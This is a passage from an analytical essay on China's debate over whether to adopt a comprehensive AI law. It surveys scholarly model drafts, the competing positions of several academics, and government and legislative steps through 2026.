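The same disagreement runs through the debate on whether China should replace its separate rules with a comprehensive AI law. The government announced plans for one in June 2023, and observers expected a first draft in late 2024. Before then, a group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wrote a model law, which DigiChina published in English as *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). A second version and a rival "scholars' draft" followed in 2024, neither with any legal force. The editors who introduced *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a forum on the subject, thought that most academics now wanted faster legislation but still disagreed about its aims, structure and particular rules.

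Xu and Zhang (2024), in *人工智能立法：欧盟经验与中国路径*, warn against *fan anquanhua* (泛安全化), the habit of treating every question as a matter of *anquan* (safety or security). They propose writing a clear safety floor into the law, with requirements above it that vary by use. This floor resembles Liang's red line, but Liang wants the line because the technology is dangerous, whereas Xu and Zhang want theirs partly to stop officials from going further. The floor would restrain officials only if the law defined it narrowly, which is difficult because *anquan* covers everything from runaway machines to remarks about Taiwan.

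*中國人工智能立法* (2026), an essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, criticizes legislation driven by "risk anxiety". Its author thinks people who want early, strict and complete regulation treat risks from different stages of the technology as one. A law built around a list of dangers would then overlook the more useful question of whether a particular system suits a particular task.

Others doubt that one big law is a good idea. Yao Xu of Fudan University argues for "moving fast in small steps" in *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (Yao, 2026). He points to the EU, which he thinks legislated early and is now struggling to adapt its act. He would rather improve existing rules, and asks whether the filing system needs reform after nearly three years. He also argues that rules provide certainty, a point Liang did not make in his 2024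 interview, and that clear rules show companies what is worth building.

Regulating in small steps also has drawbacks. In *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开*, Wang Yi (2026) complains that rules scattered over many laws leave some matters unregulated and regulate others twice. She wants a dedicated law whose purpose is trust, because she thinks balancing safety against innovation and efficiency only moves the loss from one to another. That seems too hopeful to me as a general claim about law, because a safety test that takes three months delays a product whether or not people trust the result. Her point about gaps is stronger, and the missing duties on dangerous models are an example.

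Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the Academy of Social Sciences, recommends regulating particular fields first and passing a unified law when the time is ripe. In an interview with Legal Daily, *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026), he says the first stage should include regulatory sandboxes and tolerance for honest errors. One of his conditions for the unified law is that lawmakers understand the underlying patterns of AI's development. If Liang is right that science cannot explain what large models do, that condition could take a long time to meet. Zhi also wants to give the existing rules on filing and security assessment a higher legal rank, which officials could do without understanding the models any better.

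The government's own position has shifted toward comprehensive legislation. In the spring of 2025, Zhou Guangquan, a senior member of the national legislature and dean of Tsinghua's law school, saw no urgent need for a comprehensive law and was reluctant to copy the EU's risk-based approach, according to MLex's *China's legislature weighs AI regulation, cites need for research, gradual approach* (2025). On 11 May 2026, the State Council published a plan to speed up "comprehensive legislation" for the healthy development of AI. The legislature's plan, published the same day, was more cautious. According to Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026), it directed the responsible bodies to proceed with research and drafting, with a review to follow "as circumstances allow".

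The State Council also continued to take small steps. MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) lists separate work on data, computing power, algorithms and major uses of AI. Local governments are experimenting too, and *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in the state magazine Outlook (瞭望), describes local AI legislation as exploratory work for later national rules on safety.

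On 31 July the state planning commission again promised to speed up the AI law, TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026) reported. The commission held another briefing on 3 November, and the next day Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted that China still had no unified national AI law. The legislature's standing committee ended its session on 6 November after adopting laws on cross-border corruption and Antarctic activities, among others, and ratifying the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) mentions no AI law among those adopted.

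Liang's statements fit several outcomes of this debate. He insists on compulsory limits and praises flexible methods, which suggests that he would want some binding rules that officials could revise. A short law with a few red lines would meet both conditions, as would Yao's small steps if some of them were compulsory. In the statements discussed above, Liang does not commit himself to a comprehensive law, a date for one, or either of the scholars' drafts.
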